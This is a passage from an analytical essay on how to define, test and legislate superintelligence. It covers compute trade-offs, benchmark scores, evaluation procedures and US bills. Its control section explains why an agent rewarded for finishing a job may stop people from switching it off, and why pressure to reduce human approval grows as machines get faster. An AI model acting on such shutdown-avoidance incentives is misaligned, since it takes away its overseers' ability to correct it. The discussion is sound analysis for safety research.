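Therefore, no finite machine can answer every question at once with unlimited thought for each. This goal contradicts itself, so better engineering won't help. An infinite machine would avoid the contradiction, but physics rules it out.

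Goldfeder and colleagues make a related argument against definitions that cover every computable task. They write that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. That is true if the shares are equal, but a system could spend half its energy on the first task, a quarter on the second and so on, leaving some for each. A weaker version of their argument still holds, since a system with 1,000 units of energy can give a full unit to at most 1,000 tasks.

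### A million conversations or a thousand problems

An ordinary customer-service system can already satisfy the modest readings of all three capabilities, so those readings don't contradict one another. Nobody has found a contradiction in a superhuman version either. However, computing power used for one capability isn't available for the others.

Suppose a developer's hardware can hold a million conversations at once, each using one unit of computation. The developer could instead give 1,000 problems 1,000 units each. If ability grows with the logarithm of computation, as Altman claims, the system's ability on each problem would rise by three equal steps, one for each tenfold increase in computation. The system would be more intelligent on each problem, but it could work on only a thousandth as many at once.

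Which is better depends on what a tenfold step is worth. Suppose an answer with one unit of computation is worth 1, and each tenfold step multiplies its value by *v*. After *s* steps, the total value is

1,000,000 × (*v*/10)*ˢ*.

| Problems served | Units for each | Total value if *v* = 2 | Total value if *v* = 10 | Total value if *v* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
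| 100,000 | 10 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,000,000 |

Concentrating the computation on a few problems is worthwhile only if ten times as much thought makes an answer more than ten times as valuable. This is rarely true of a request for a recipe, but it may be true of a search for a new antibiotic, where a nearly right answer has little value. A sensible developer would therefore concentrate some of the computation and spread the rest across many requests. Current models also stop benefiting from extra thought fairly soon, so a thousandfold increase may improve answers less than a logarithmic relationship would imply.

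Altman (2025) described a choice of this kind in a post called "Abundant Intelligence". With ten gigawatts of computing, he wrote, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on Earth, and a shortage would force people to choose between them. He proposed building enough computing capacity to avoid the choice. More hardware improves both options but doesn't remove the choice. With ten times the hardware, the developer in the example could either hold ten million conversations or give 1,000 problems 10,000 units each.

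OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) promises more capable intelligence, for more people, at a lower cost. Better chips and algorithms can improve all three from year to year. But on any given day, computers being used to improve one person's answer can't also serve someone else.

Persistence uses the same computers. If demand is spread evenly, an agent that runs all day takes up capacity that could serve 144 people who each chat with a model for ten minutes a day. If the agent also uses 1,000 times as much computation per minute, it takes the place of 144,000 users.

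Learning on the job also requires ongoing computation, and the amount depends on where the system stores what it learns. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that saved lessons as notes with agents that trained the lessons into their weights. The agents that trained lessons into their weights had to read 63% less text when writing and 88% less when making charts.

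Breadth can also reduce skill at particular tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues describe "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same weights. They doubt that a system built to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would beat a specialist at either. But learning one skill can also help with several tasks, as when a model uses arithmetic in bookkeeping and astronomy. Many large models also reduce the competition by directing each piece of text to a few specialised groups of weights, though this requires more memory. Goldfeder and colleagues take such models as evidence that generality depends on specialisation, but they could also be evidence that one system can be both broad and skilled.

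### Which copy knows what

When a developer releases a model, all its copies are identical. If each copy then learns from its own users, their knowledge soon differs. After a year, for example, a copy used in a foundry will have learned about castings, and one used in a law office will have learned about leases.

In June 2025, Altman wrote in consecutive sentences that the industry was building "a brain for the world" and that it would be "extremely personalized", which promises both one shared system and many different ones. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* sets the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. If each one learned from its owner, there would be about eight billion different systems.

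Wang and colleagues measured how much such copies might have in common. They had 30 people each do 20 tasks with an AI agent. Half were doctoral students writing scientific abstracts, and the others were professionals making charts. The researchers turned each person's corrections into a list of criteria for good work. About 70% of a person's criteria were shared, meaning they also appeared on more than 60% of the other people's lists for the same task. The rest were personal. For example, one writer liked numbered points and another avoided them.

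The shared part is a good reason to pool what copies learn. Even agents that adapted to one person got better by up to 8.8% on the shared criteria. The obvious way to pool it is to merge the copies' weights. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents that learn in stages, gives the usual formula:

merged weights = starting weights + Σ λₖ × (weights of copy *k* − starting weights).

The number λₖ sets how much of what copy *k* has learned goes into the merged model. The method makes sense only because all the copies started from the same weights and their weights haven't diverged too far since.

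Suppose one weight controls how readily a model uses numbered points, and it starts at 0. Training raises it to 1 in Anna's copy and lowers it to −1 in Ben's. With λ = 1/2 for each copy, the merged weight is 0, so the merged model loses both changes. If the two copies instead learned unrelated things, stored in different weights, λ = 1/2 would keep only half of each change, while λ = 1 would keep both in full. Real copies have some changes that conflict and some that don't, so no single λ suits them all. *ACLArena* finds that the merged model's abilities vary greatly with the choice of λ.

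Newer methods choose the amount separately for different weights. *BACAM* (2026) describes one that merged four separately trained agents into a model that averaged a 62.8% success rate on four interactive tasks, compared with 41.1% for the best earlier method. But four agents are far fewer than eight billion, and later research would still have to make the result independent of the order in which the agents are merged. Wang and colleagues, who tried merging both notes and weights across users, call effective merging an open challenge.

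Copies could also share their experiences instead of their finished weights. Genewein and colleagues list this among the advantages of digital minds, since identical copies can exchange even the raw adjustments that training makes to their weights. If every copy applied every other copy's adjustments, they would all stay identical, though learning so much could make them forget older skills. Genewein and colleagues also warn that watching another agent's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. For instance, a record might show that a medical copy ordered a blood test, but not that the patient looked pale.

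Some experience should never be pooled. A copy that works for one side in a lawsuit must not share what it learns with the copy that works for the other side, however good merging becomes. Anna's and Ben's preferences are easier to handle. Anna likes numbered points and Ben doesn't, but these facts are compatible, so a shared system can store both, provided it knows who is asking.

"The system knows Polish employment law" could therefore mean that every copy knows it or that at least one does. Requiring every copy to know it is too strict for a system that learns at work, because a single new copy would make the claim false. Requiring only one is too generous if a user in Kraków is connected to the foundry's copy. The user needs the system to be able to send the question to a copy that knows the answer and is allowed to give it.

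### Capability and control

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems", which makes autonomy part of the goal. OpenAI also says that people must remain in control. A system can always do both what it judges best and what people tell it only if its judgement never conflicts with their instructions. But autonomy and control are compatible if neither is taken as absolute. For example, a surgeon works largely on her own judgement, but she doesn't operate if the patient withdraws consent.

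Keeping an agent under human control slows its work, and the share of time lost grows as machines get faster. Suppose an agent takes one step a minute and needs a person's approval after every 20 steps, and the person takes half an hour to reply. Each round takes 50 minutes, and the agent is working for 40% of that time. If a new model is ten times as fast, each round takes 32 minutes and the agent works for only 6% of it, so the work gets done only about 1.6 times as fast. The agent could do other jobs while it waits, but for an urgent job the easiest way to save time is to ask for approval less often. Genewein and colleagues expect pressure to do this because human feedback is slow and expensive.

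A system may also have an incentive to avoid control. An agent that gets a reward for finishing a job, and nothing if someone switches it off, can expect more reward if it keeps people away from the switch. One proposed remedy is to give it the same reward in both cases, so that it gains nothing by preventing shutdown. But then it also gains nothing by repairing the switch if it breaks. Genewein and colleagues describe resistance to shutdown as a technical problem with known theoretical solutions, though they admit that nobody has yet turned these into guarantees for the most advanced systems. Even with that caveat, their description seems too optimistic. One of the solutions they cite is a 2015 paper on "corrigibility" by Nate Soares and colleagues, who found that no proposal they examined had all the properties they wanted, and called the problem wide open.

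Developers who promise both capability and control may have stated one goal or two, depending on what they would count as success. An engineer who promises a bridge that carries 40-tonne lorries and doesn't collapse has one goal with two conditions, and a bridge that met only the first would be a failure. The company Safe Superintelligence described its aim as a single goal of this kind and put the safety condition in its name. *Keep the Future Human* similarly includes "guaranteed control" in its definition of tool AI, a more modest kind of AI.

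Most developers have stated two goals, which are to build superintelligence and to keep it under control. A system that nobody could switch off might still meet OpenAI's definition of superintelligence. Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" suggests first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This order is reasonable, but it leaves open what to do if the first step takes 20 years longer than the second. A developer with both goals needs a rule for when they conflict, unless it adds control to its definition of superintelligence, so that an uncontrollable system would count as a failure however capable it was.

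### One agent, a fleet or a set of services

So far, "one system" has sometimes meant a single agent and sometimes a million copies. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed another possibility, comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, developers build many separate services, each for a limited kind of task, and people or programs combine them, so no single agent has to be superintelligent.

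*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains how separate AI services could work together. One service might provide a model of the world, another might make plans and a third might choose between them, with each passing its output to the next. Each has limited resources and a short-term goal, but together they can be very competent. Some services can also develop and train new ones when a customer wants help with a task that no existing service covers. Drexler thought of general intelligence as this ability to keep adding services.

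A collection like this could have all three capabilities even if none of its parts did. A translation service can't answer chemistry questions, stops when it reaches the end of the document and may not improve with more computing power. The collection can cover both translation and chemistry, keep running while individual services start and stop, and grow as developers add more. Anthropic's C compiler project is an example of this kind of persistence, since it lasted longer than any of its sessions.

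More recent papers develop the same idea. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that a society of specialists could have many of the useful properties of AGI without "a single omniscient model", if the specialists cover enough fields, settle their disagreements and pass information to one another. *Position* (2026) goes further and claims that coordinated groups of agents generalise far better than one large model and need far fewer examples. Experiments with real teams have had mixed results.

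Drexler's model may not avoid the conflict between capability and control, even though people can inspect and replace a service that does one small job. Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to push developers towards combining such abilities in fully autonomous agents. Inspecting each service also wouldn't reveal what a group of them was going to do, because a group can reach conclusions that most of its members reject. Suppose three services decide whether to launch a product, which should happen only if it is both safe and profitable. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is only safe, and the third thinks it is only profitable. If they vote on each question separately, "safe" and "profitable" each win by two to one, so the group launches the product. Yet two of the three would have voted against the launch if asked directly. The philosophers Christian List and Philip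 Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group can be an agent in its own right, with views that differ from its members'.

Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of copies as a single ASI because it is hard to say where an individual ends and a collective begins. They require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts, a standard high enough that the distinction doesn't matter. They add that if millions or billions of human-level systems each ran far faster than a person, it would be hard to deny that the collective had gone beyond AGI, even though no single copy had.

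One objection to counting collectives is that we would then have had superintelligence for a long time. Boeing can design an airliner, which no individual can, and scientists together have discovered far more than any one of them could. Genewein and colleagues write that human intelligence adds up to "superintelligent social and organizational entities", and cite an argument that bureaucracies and markets are already a kind of artificial intelligence.

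Their high standard resolves most of this. They compare an ASI with a group at its best, and a company, which is usually a badly coordinated group, can't outperform the best version of itself. Companies today have better tools than the example group, which has only 2010 technology, so a modern chipmaker might well beat that group at designing chips. But it wouldn't beat the group at virtually everything else.

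Science is a harder case, because it covers many more subjects and involves millions of people rather than tens of thousands. Given a century, it could probably solve problems that the group in the example couldn't solve in ten years. But it is too slow to count as an ASI, because Genewein and colleagues also expect an ASI to do the group's work in a tenth of the time or less. Science also consists mostly of people, so it isn't artificial in the ordinary sense.

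That last point works less well for a company with ten employees and a million AI agents. One could test how much of the company's ability is artificial by having the employees stop work for a year. If the company did just as well, the agents alone would be the system. If it got stuck in the first week because nobody could decide which agent should do what, the employees would be part of the system too.

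## How to judge a claim that superintelligence has been reached

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). No developer has published a test for superintelligence, so if one claims to have reached it, people outside the company will need their own procedure for deciding whether to believe the claim.

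### Seven steps

1. Name the definition in writing. A system can meet one definition and fall short of another, so a claim that doesn't say which one it relies on can't be wrong.
2. Choose tasks that the system hasn't seen. Examiners can write them after training has finished and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if anybody altered a single character. They release the tasks themselves when the tests are over.
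3. Match time, tools and money. If the system can search the web and use $5,000 of computing on each problem, the experts should have the web and $5,000 too. If that isn't practical, the result should state both budgets.
4. Set the margin. "Far exceeds" needs a number, such as half as many errors as the best expert makes.
5. Test each domain separately, and require a pass in each.
6. Repeat the tests. Ten successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that a system fails less than about 26% of the time. To get that figure below 1%, it has to succeed about 300 times in a row.
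7. Let outsiders check. People with no stake in the result should run the tests, see the full records and be free to publish the failures.

Judges have to settle the definition, tasks, budgets and required margin before they see any results. Otherwise a developer can run many comparisons and report only the favorable ones.

Rejecting a claim takes much less testing than confirming it. Most definitions cover "virtually all" tasks, so examiners can start with the domains where they expect the system to be worst. If it fails several of those, they can stop without paying for experts in the remaining domains.

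The experts also need a reason to try. A leading chemist who gets a flat fee for tedious work may lose to a system she would beat if she cared about the problem, so some of her pay should depend on how well she does.

### The AAI scale

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) turns several of these steps into formulas. Its AAI scale, named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by energy use, ranks AI systems by how well they work on their own. The levels run from AAI-0 (fixed scripts) to AAI-4 (full AGI) and AAI-5 (superintelligence).

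An AAI-5 system has to beat groups of human experts, or the best existing automated systems, in every family of tasks. A family contains at least five related tasks, and each attempt gets a score from 0 to 1. The system's lead on a task is its score minus the experts' score, and its margin in a family of *n* tasks is

margin = average lead / (standard deviation of the leads / √*n*).

The part in brackets is the standard error, an estimate of how far chance could throw off the average. Chojecki suggests a minimum margin of 2. In a large family, a system no better than the experts would reach that margin by luck only about 2% of the time.

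Coverage is the share of families in which the system reaches the minimum margin. The condition requires coverage of at least 0.95, but it also requires the minimum margin in every family, which would make coverage 1. Chojecki points this out and says he keeps the 0.95 as a reminder.

The two versions can give quite different results. Suppose a system's true margin is 3 in each of 20 families, and chance pushes its measured margin below 2 about 16% of the time in any given family. The system then has a 3% chance of passing all 20 families and a 15% chance of passing at least 19. It will probably fail under either version, even though it is better than the experts in every family.

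Examiners could avoid this by putting more tasks in each family, but then a system could pass with a lead that hardly anyone would notice. Suppose a system leads the experts by an average of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With five tasks its margin is 0.22, so it fails. With 400 tasks its margin is 2, so it passes, although it is no better than before. The formula measures how sure we can be that a system is better than the experts, not how much better it is. Examiners could fix this by also requiring a minimum lead.

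AAI-5 also requires the system to provide good value for money and to keep adding tools or revising itself in ways that measurably help. A system that beat every expert at everything but never changed would therefore not count as superintelligent.

Some of Chojecki's ideas would improve any test of persistence. At one of the lower levels, a system must keep at least 80% of its overall score for a week, without human repairs, while examiners change the websites and software it relies on. If a system is said to have improved itself by installing a new tool, examiners remove the tool and check that the improvement disappears.

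The scale leaves most of the difficult choices open, including the families, the experts, the weights and nearly all the constants in the formulas. Chojecki wants examiners to publish their choices in advance. That stops them from moving the threshold later, but two laboratories could publish different choices and reach opposite verdicts on the same system. He hasn't released any tasks or tested a real system, so no system has an official place on the scale.

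He also offers a proof that a system at AAI-3, which he calls "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 in a finite time. The proof assumes that the system's margin over the experts grows by at least a fixed amount with each unit of resources until it is large enough. Any margin that grows this way will eventually reach a given size, so the proof assumes most of what a sceptic would want him to prove.

### Judging the definition

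Judges can check whether a definition is fit for purpose before applying it. In a framework published in June 2026, Aguilera Briones rates each definition of AGI as low, partial or high on five questions. Can competent people agree on whether a system has passed? Does the definition require breadth across domains that are fixed before anyone sees the results? Does it specify whether the system has to act on its own? Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with? Will it mean the same thing in a few years? He doesn't combine the ratings into a total because that would hide what people disagree about.

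On the first question, he writes that a definition can be passed only if it can also be failed. None of the definitions he examined got the highest mark on all five questions.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition and who may change it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies success, and whether anyone can appeal. A buyer would want to know whether a definition's author profits from it, though that wouldn't make the definition false.

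OpenAI and Microsoft's old definition of AGI, which required AI that could generate $100 billion in profits, shows why both parts are useful. The definition would do well on the first question but badly on breadth, since one very popular product might earn that much. The audit would record that the two companies with the most at stake in the verdict wrote the definition.

Aguilera Briones designed the framework for public verdicts and accepts that people with other purposes would weigh the questions differently. An official who wants early warning of danger, for example, may prefer a rule that sometimes gives false alarms.

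### How a good score can mislead

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player must work out by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. On 3 September, ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because they came from different harnesses. The lower score came from a standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the text available to it as it works. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test, while The Next Web ran the headline "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model".

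The standard harness is the better one for comparing OpenAI's model with Anthropic's. For a claim about what a whole system can do, the higher score seems fair, since a person playing an unfamiliar game may take notes. Examiners would need to confirm that the harness used for the higher score contains no help with these particular games, and the developer should have to choose it before the test. Neither score could show that Astra is superhuman at solving the environments, because people can already solve all of them.

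Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was long the standard test of AI coding. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and it stopped treating the benchmark as a good measure of coding ability. In June Epoch AI released a new version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which corrected errors in 42% of the problems.

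Errors in an answer key matter most when a system is very good. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that is always right scores 95%, while one that has memorised the key scores 100%. Examiners who trust the key will rank the second system above the first. They should therefore look closely at every answer from a strong system that is marked wrong, and let the developer challenge the key before independent experts.

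### Uneven profiles

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems. The best system scored about 5% when Epoch released the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do original AI research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

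Someone who thinks superintelligence is close can point out that Astra came out after that study and might do better, that two papers are a very small sample, and that NeurIPS also rejects most papers written by people. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 also shows that a weakness can disappear quickly. A sceptic can reply that mathematics problems with definite answers are unusually easy to train on. In METR's tests in November, models still did badly at work that needed judgement, such as designing useful tests for AI systems. On balance, the evidence suggests that at the end of 2026 models were still better at solving set problems than at choosing good ones, though nobody has measured how fast that gap is closing.

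A system can be better than people at most parts of a job and still be worse at the whole job. Suppose a research project has ten steps, and the system does nine of them correctly 99% of the time but succeeds at the other, choosing a worthwhile question, only 20% of the time. Its chance of getting through the project is 0.99⁹ × 0.2, or about 18%. A researcher who gets each step right 90% of the time has a chance of about 35%, almost twice as high, even though she is worse than the system at nine of the ten steps.

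The way examiners combine scores also determines how much a weakness counts. Suppose a system scores 0.9 in eight areas and 0.1 in a ninth. Its ordinary average is 0.81, and its geometric average, which Chojecki uses, is 0.71. He also suggests an optional penalty for unevenness, which multiplies the geometric average by the square root of the lowest score divided by the median. This lowers the result to 0.24. Readers who see only one of these numbers can't tell how much it depends on the method, so examiners should publish all nine scores.

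### Judges who are weaker than the system

People may be able to judge a system more intelligent than they are, because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He reportedly said that finding those factors had taken him "three years of Sundays", but a patient schoolchild could check them in an afternoon.

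If a system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a fairly small program can check every step, including steps that no person understands. People then only have to make sure that the theorem is stated as intended and that the checker has no bugs. A proof in ordinary prose is much harder to check, so mathematicians can spend months on one that is supposed to settle a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

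Weaker judges can check other kinds of answer by running an experiment or waiting for the outcome. A randomised trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why. Anyone can see who won a game of chess, or whether a forecast for the year was right once the year is over. But these checks can be slow. Testing whether a drug adds 20 years to people's lives might take decades.

Some answers can't be checked by proof or experiment. If a system recommends that a country raise its retirement age to 70, nobody can observe the same country both with and without the change. Judges may reward the advice that sounds best, and a very capable system could be good at sounding right even when it is wrong.

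One way to test such a claim is to look for contradictions in the system's answers. Fluri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that a superhuman chess program sometimes gave different evaluations of equivalent positions, such as mirror images. At least one of the two evaluations had to be wrong, and people can see that without being grandmasters. But a system can be consistently wrong, so passing such a check proves little.

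Another method is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. That is encouraging, but the debaters could support their arguments with verified quotations from the story, whereas a debate about the retirement age would have no such text to settle it.

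When no one can check the answers to a task, examiners can often show that a system is bad at it, and perhaps that it is as good as the judges themselves, but not that it is far better. Many cognitive tasks are like this, which makes a claim about "virtually all" of them harder to confirm. Honest examiners would have to list such tasks as undecided, and a definition of superintelligence should state how many undecided tasks are too many.

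### Verdicts on the best current systems

The table applies four definitions to the best AI systems available in late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

| Definition of superintelligence | What would decide it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (2025): surpasses human intelligence "in every way" | Finding one ability in which people are better | Not reached. In METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. |
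| Genewein and colleagues (2026): reliably outperforms tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, on virtually all tasks | Solving problems that have defeated whole fields, in field after field | Not reached. Agents still fail many research tasks that take one person a few hours. |
| OpenAI (2026): outperforms the smartest humans even when AI helps them | Knowing which tasks OpenAI means and which AI helps | No verdict possible |
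| Chojecki's AAI-5 (2025): beats expert groups in every family of tasks, with further conditions | Tasks and thresholds, which nobody has published | Untested |

The claim fails under two of the four definitions, and those verdicts are fairly safe because both definitions are so strict. Even a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't change them, since that is only one problem. We can't yet reach a verdict under the other two definitions.

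### When money depends on the word

The best-known contract that depends on such a definition is between OpenAI and Microsoft. Originally, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's newer technology once OpenAI's board decided that the company had built AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible. With the $100 billion profit test, the two companies at least had something they could measure.

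When Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement in October 2025, they gave a panel of independent experts the job of deciding whether AGI had been reached, and they reduced the consequences of that decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. But OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, so how the experts interpreted an undefined term could still have been worth billions of dollars.

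In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a maximum amount, regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves. The companies had earlier made the definition more precise, then let outsiders decide whether it had been met. Other companies considering a contract that depends on reaching "superintelligence" could save legal fees by using a fixed date instead.

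### When the law depends on the word

President Trump's Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (signed 29 September 2026), tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their reports, websites and other documents that aren't laws. According to MeriTalk, the order defines the new term to cover the same systems as the legal definition of AI. That definition includes machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people.

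In a way this definition is the clearest of all. It is consistent, officials can usually tell what it covers, and engineers met it decades ago. But it makes the word "superintelligence" useless for its original purpose. Agencies also don't have to revise old contracts or regulations, so a department could call the same chatbot AI in its contract and SI in its annual report.

The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact and to say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The proposal was due around 28 November, and it isn't clear whether he met the deadline.

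While Trump was promoting the word "superintelligence", Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were trying to ban superintelligence in the word's earlier sense. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would prohibit it permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

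Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence as they worked on their bill. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. That definition is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and it arguably covers systems already on sale. By 23 September, the definition had changed to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The new version is narrower, but it still doesn't specify which humans, which domains or by how much.

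These gaps matter more in a criminal law than in a company's blog post, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. An engineer facing 20 years in prison could argue that the law is too vague because it doesn't define how many domains count as "most".

The bill also covers any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, however narrow its abilities. A system that could design an unstoppable virus but couldn't write a letter would count as a superintelligence. This is an odd use of the word, but banning such systems is sensible, and the definition doesn't require comparing them with people. The capability is hard to test, though, because examiners can't let a system try to destroy humanity. They would have to rely on simulations and on tests of separate abilities, such as breaking into computers or planning an attack.

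The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI is based on a measure that is much easier to check. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules.

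An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill's purpose is to collect test results to guide Congress, not to ban anything. CongressDocket's summary says the bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation, superhuman cognitive performance and a potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The definition therefore combines generality, persistence and a kind of scaling.

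| Measure | What counts as superintelligence | Computing threshold | Do today's best systems count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Anything that is legally AI | None | Yes |
| Early summary of the Sanders–Casar bill | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | None given | Arguably |
| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | Exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | 10²⁵ operations, for the pause | Unclear |
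| S. 2938 | Long-term autonomous operation, superhuman performance and potential self-modification | 10²⁶ operations, for advanced AI | Probably not |

The difference between the two computing thresholds is smaller than it looks, because training runs could grow tenfold in about 21 months at the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate for spending and hardware. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed threshold. At the rate of algorithmic improvement estimated in the same paper, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today will take about 10²⁴ in two years and no longer be covered. The annual adjustment could deal with this if the department were willing to lower the figure.

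Other proposals avoid defining superintelligence by regulating something easier to observe. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* cites a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and there is strong public support. But the draft itself would stop the construction of data centres, which inspectors can locate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to add audits of recursive self-improvement to another bill, the FRONTIER Act. This would regulate the use of AI to build AI without anyone having to decide how intelligent the result is.

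The Sanders–Casar bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari has since called for them to put a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda from the first day. A ban would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs and could then specify how many domains count as "most".

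## What reaching it would and would not bring

Legislators want to ban superintelligence and developers want to build it largely because both expect it to change the world. Developers promise cures, cheap energy and faster science. In November 2025 OpenAI also listed new materials, better climate modelling and personalised education. The developers' definitions describe only what a system can do, so a laboratory could meet any of them before a single patient had been cured.

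The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh writes in Arab News that once AI can improve its own code, a century of progress could in principle take a few years or less. That depends on how much of the century people would have spent thinking, rather than waiting for experiments, building things and getting permission.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects two extreme views. One is that a very capable system would transform the world within days. The other is that it would add very little, because data and institutions limit the speed of progress.

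Amodei borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to something is the extra output from adding a little more of it while everything else stays the same. An air force with ten planes and ten pilots gains almost nothing from an eleventh pilot. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. It might help a great deal with proving a theorem, but it would hardly help at all with growing an oak tree.

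Amodei names five things that would limit even a very capable system. First, physical processes take time, so bacteria may need days to grow and an animal experiment may take months. Second, good data may be missing. For example, Amodei once collected data on proteins that didn't show which cells the proteins came from. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that greater intelligence hardly helps predict them. Fourth, human institutions impose laws, trials and paperwork. Fifth, even a very capable system would have to obey the laws of physics.

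Only the last of these limits is absolute. Given time, a clever system might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or help design a better way to run clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects the other limits to matter most at first and to weaken over the years, but not disappear.

Genewein and colleagues call ASI neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they point to physical limits. An experiment that nobody can simulate precisely enough has to run in real time. Moving matter takes time, energy and materials, even when the design is perfect. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but can't exist within a finite space or with a finite amount of energy.

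Cheap energy depends heavily on physical work. A superintelligence might design a better power station in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to pour the concrete and wait for it to harden. Even free electricity generation would cut a household's bill by only 40% if generation makes up 40% of the bill and the rest pays for wires, taxes and customer service.

These limits also make it hard to apply Genewein and colleagues' requirement that an ASI do the experts' work in a tenth of the time or less. If the task is to observe whether a treatment keeps people healthy for 20 years, no system can do it in two years. Examiners would have to leave out such tasks or time only the system's thinking.

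### How much faster biology could go

Amodei expects "powerful AI", his term for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, to speed up progress in biology at least tenfold. The next 50 to 100 years of progress would then take five to ten. He presents this as a guess but gives reasons for it.

He argues that progress in biology depends on very few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, which together arguably drive more than half of it. They are often new ways to measure or change living things. The same scientists often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but people took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects often had little money, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than resources.

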